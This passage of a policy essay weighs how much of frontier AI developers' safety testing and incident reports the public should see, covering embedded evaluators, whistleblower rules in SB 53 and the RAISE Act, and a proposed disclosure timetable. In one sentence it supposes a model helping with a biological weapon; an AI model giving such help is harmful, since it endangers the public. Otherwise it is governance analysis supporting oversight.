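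Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could learn more than a yearly auditor. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Someone who watches tests as they happen knows whether there is anything to reveal, which would remove much of the uncertainty in Dye's model. But the two pledges would inform the public only if the evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and if the company could not end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

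### Staff who report a danger

Employees often know of a problem before auditors do. California forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Employers can nearly always find another reason for firing someone, so the law gives employees who sue a strong protection. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

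SB 53's whistleblower protection covers few people. An employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer outside that work who found something alarming in another team's logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed contractors, although outside firms run some of the most important tests. Illinois also protects employees, but New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

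California protects people who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, can also protect a person who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the danger is imminent.

### The case for confidentiality

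Publishing the details of an incident can do harm. Attackers could have used a full report on the Medicare breach until the portal was repaired, and details of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous for much longer. California's legislature gave this reason for exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, finding that they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

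Confidential reports may also be more candid. A company that expects newspapers to quote its report will have its lawyers write it, and officials may learn less from it.

Trade secrets also deserve some protection, because a rival could copy an expensive training method from a detailed report. But an account of what a model did, when and to whom seldom reveals how the company trained it. A broad exemption would also help companies hide bad news. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if publishing is costly, a company can withhold bad news even when everyone knows it has news, because outsiders cannot tell whether the news is terrible or just not good enough to justify the cost.

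These objections justify keeping some details secret and delaying others, but not the permanent secrecy that California and New York now allow for incident reports. Neither exemption has an end date. The only public account either law requires is a yearly report of anonymised and combined information. An incident that California officials review in January 2027, just after the first report, might not appear in one until January 2028. So few companies train models of this size that any useful detail could identify the developer, and officials will be tempted to leave it out.

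Other fields combine confidentiality with publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board usually releases a preliminary report within about a month, long before it determines the cause.

A rule for AI incidents could work similarly. The developer would tell the regulator and any victim within 72 hours, in confidence. Within a month the regulator would publish a short notice naming the developer and the kind of harm. A full account would follow once the victim had repaired the weakness, or after 90 days at the latest. The regulator could withhold particular details for longer if it published its reasons and set a review date. Under this timetable OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia by mid-August.

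Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a frightening notice about a harmless event could damage a company. That is a reason to keep the first notice short and correct it later. Requiring notices for a wider range of incidents than California's definition covers would also help, since readers would learn more about AI risk from a steady count than from one alarming case.

New York could require much of this disclosure without a new law. The office that will administer the RAISE Act may consider extra publication requirements, and the act specifically mentions information after a critical incident. ACHRE's demand that secret programmes keep records for a later public account would be a reasonable minimum.

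### Why informing a regulator is not enough

A well-informed regulator can protect people who know nothing about a danger, for example by warning hospitals or pressing a company to fix a fault. Most people would rather have it do that than read safety reports themselves. But informing officials does not give the public a say, just as showing members of Congress the AEC's secret papers gave families in Utah no say.

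The public also needs information to judge the regulator. If a state office receives twenty incident reports and acts on none, nobody outside the office can tell whether it was right to do nothing, and an opponent at the next election cannot raise the matter. Members of the public can report incidents in California and will be able to in New York, but officials are only required to review reports from developers. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

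A government may also have its own reasons for wanting a model released or kept secret. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. States have limited power over federal work, so some exemption was probably unavoidable. But it leaves the disclosure rules weakest where the government is the customer, which is the part of the AI industry most like the AEC's work.

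In 2026 the federal government also kept its framework for reviewing advanced AI models confidential. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials examine these models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of early access. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish the framework. There are good reasons to keep a review's results secret while someone fixes the faults it finds. It is much harder to see why citizens should not know what the reviewers look for or what happens when a model fails. Voters could debate those rules without learning anything useful to an attacker.

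Publication gives people a say only if it comes while the decision can still be changed and someone is obliged to listen. California allows companies to publish a report on the day they release a model, which is too late to influence the release. A public comment period on each company's safety framework would be more useful, because a framework governs many later decisions and contains fewer secrets than a test report.

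People seem to want to be asked about AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November 2026 congressional elections. Democrats won both houses, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill.

The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That could have stopped New York from adding a public account of incidents. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let more protective state laws stand. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel was confident that Congress would pass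 a comprehensive law within a year, so New York's new office may have to decide before Congress does how much of an incident report the public can read.
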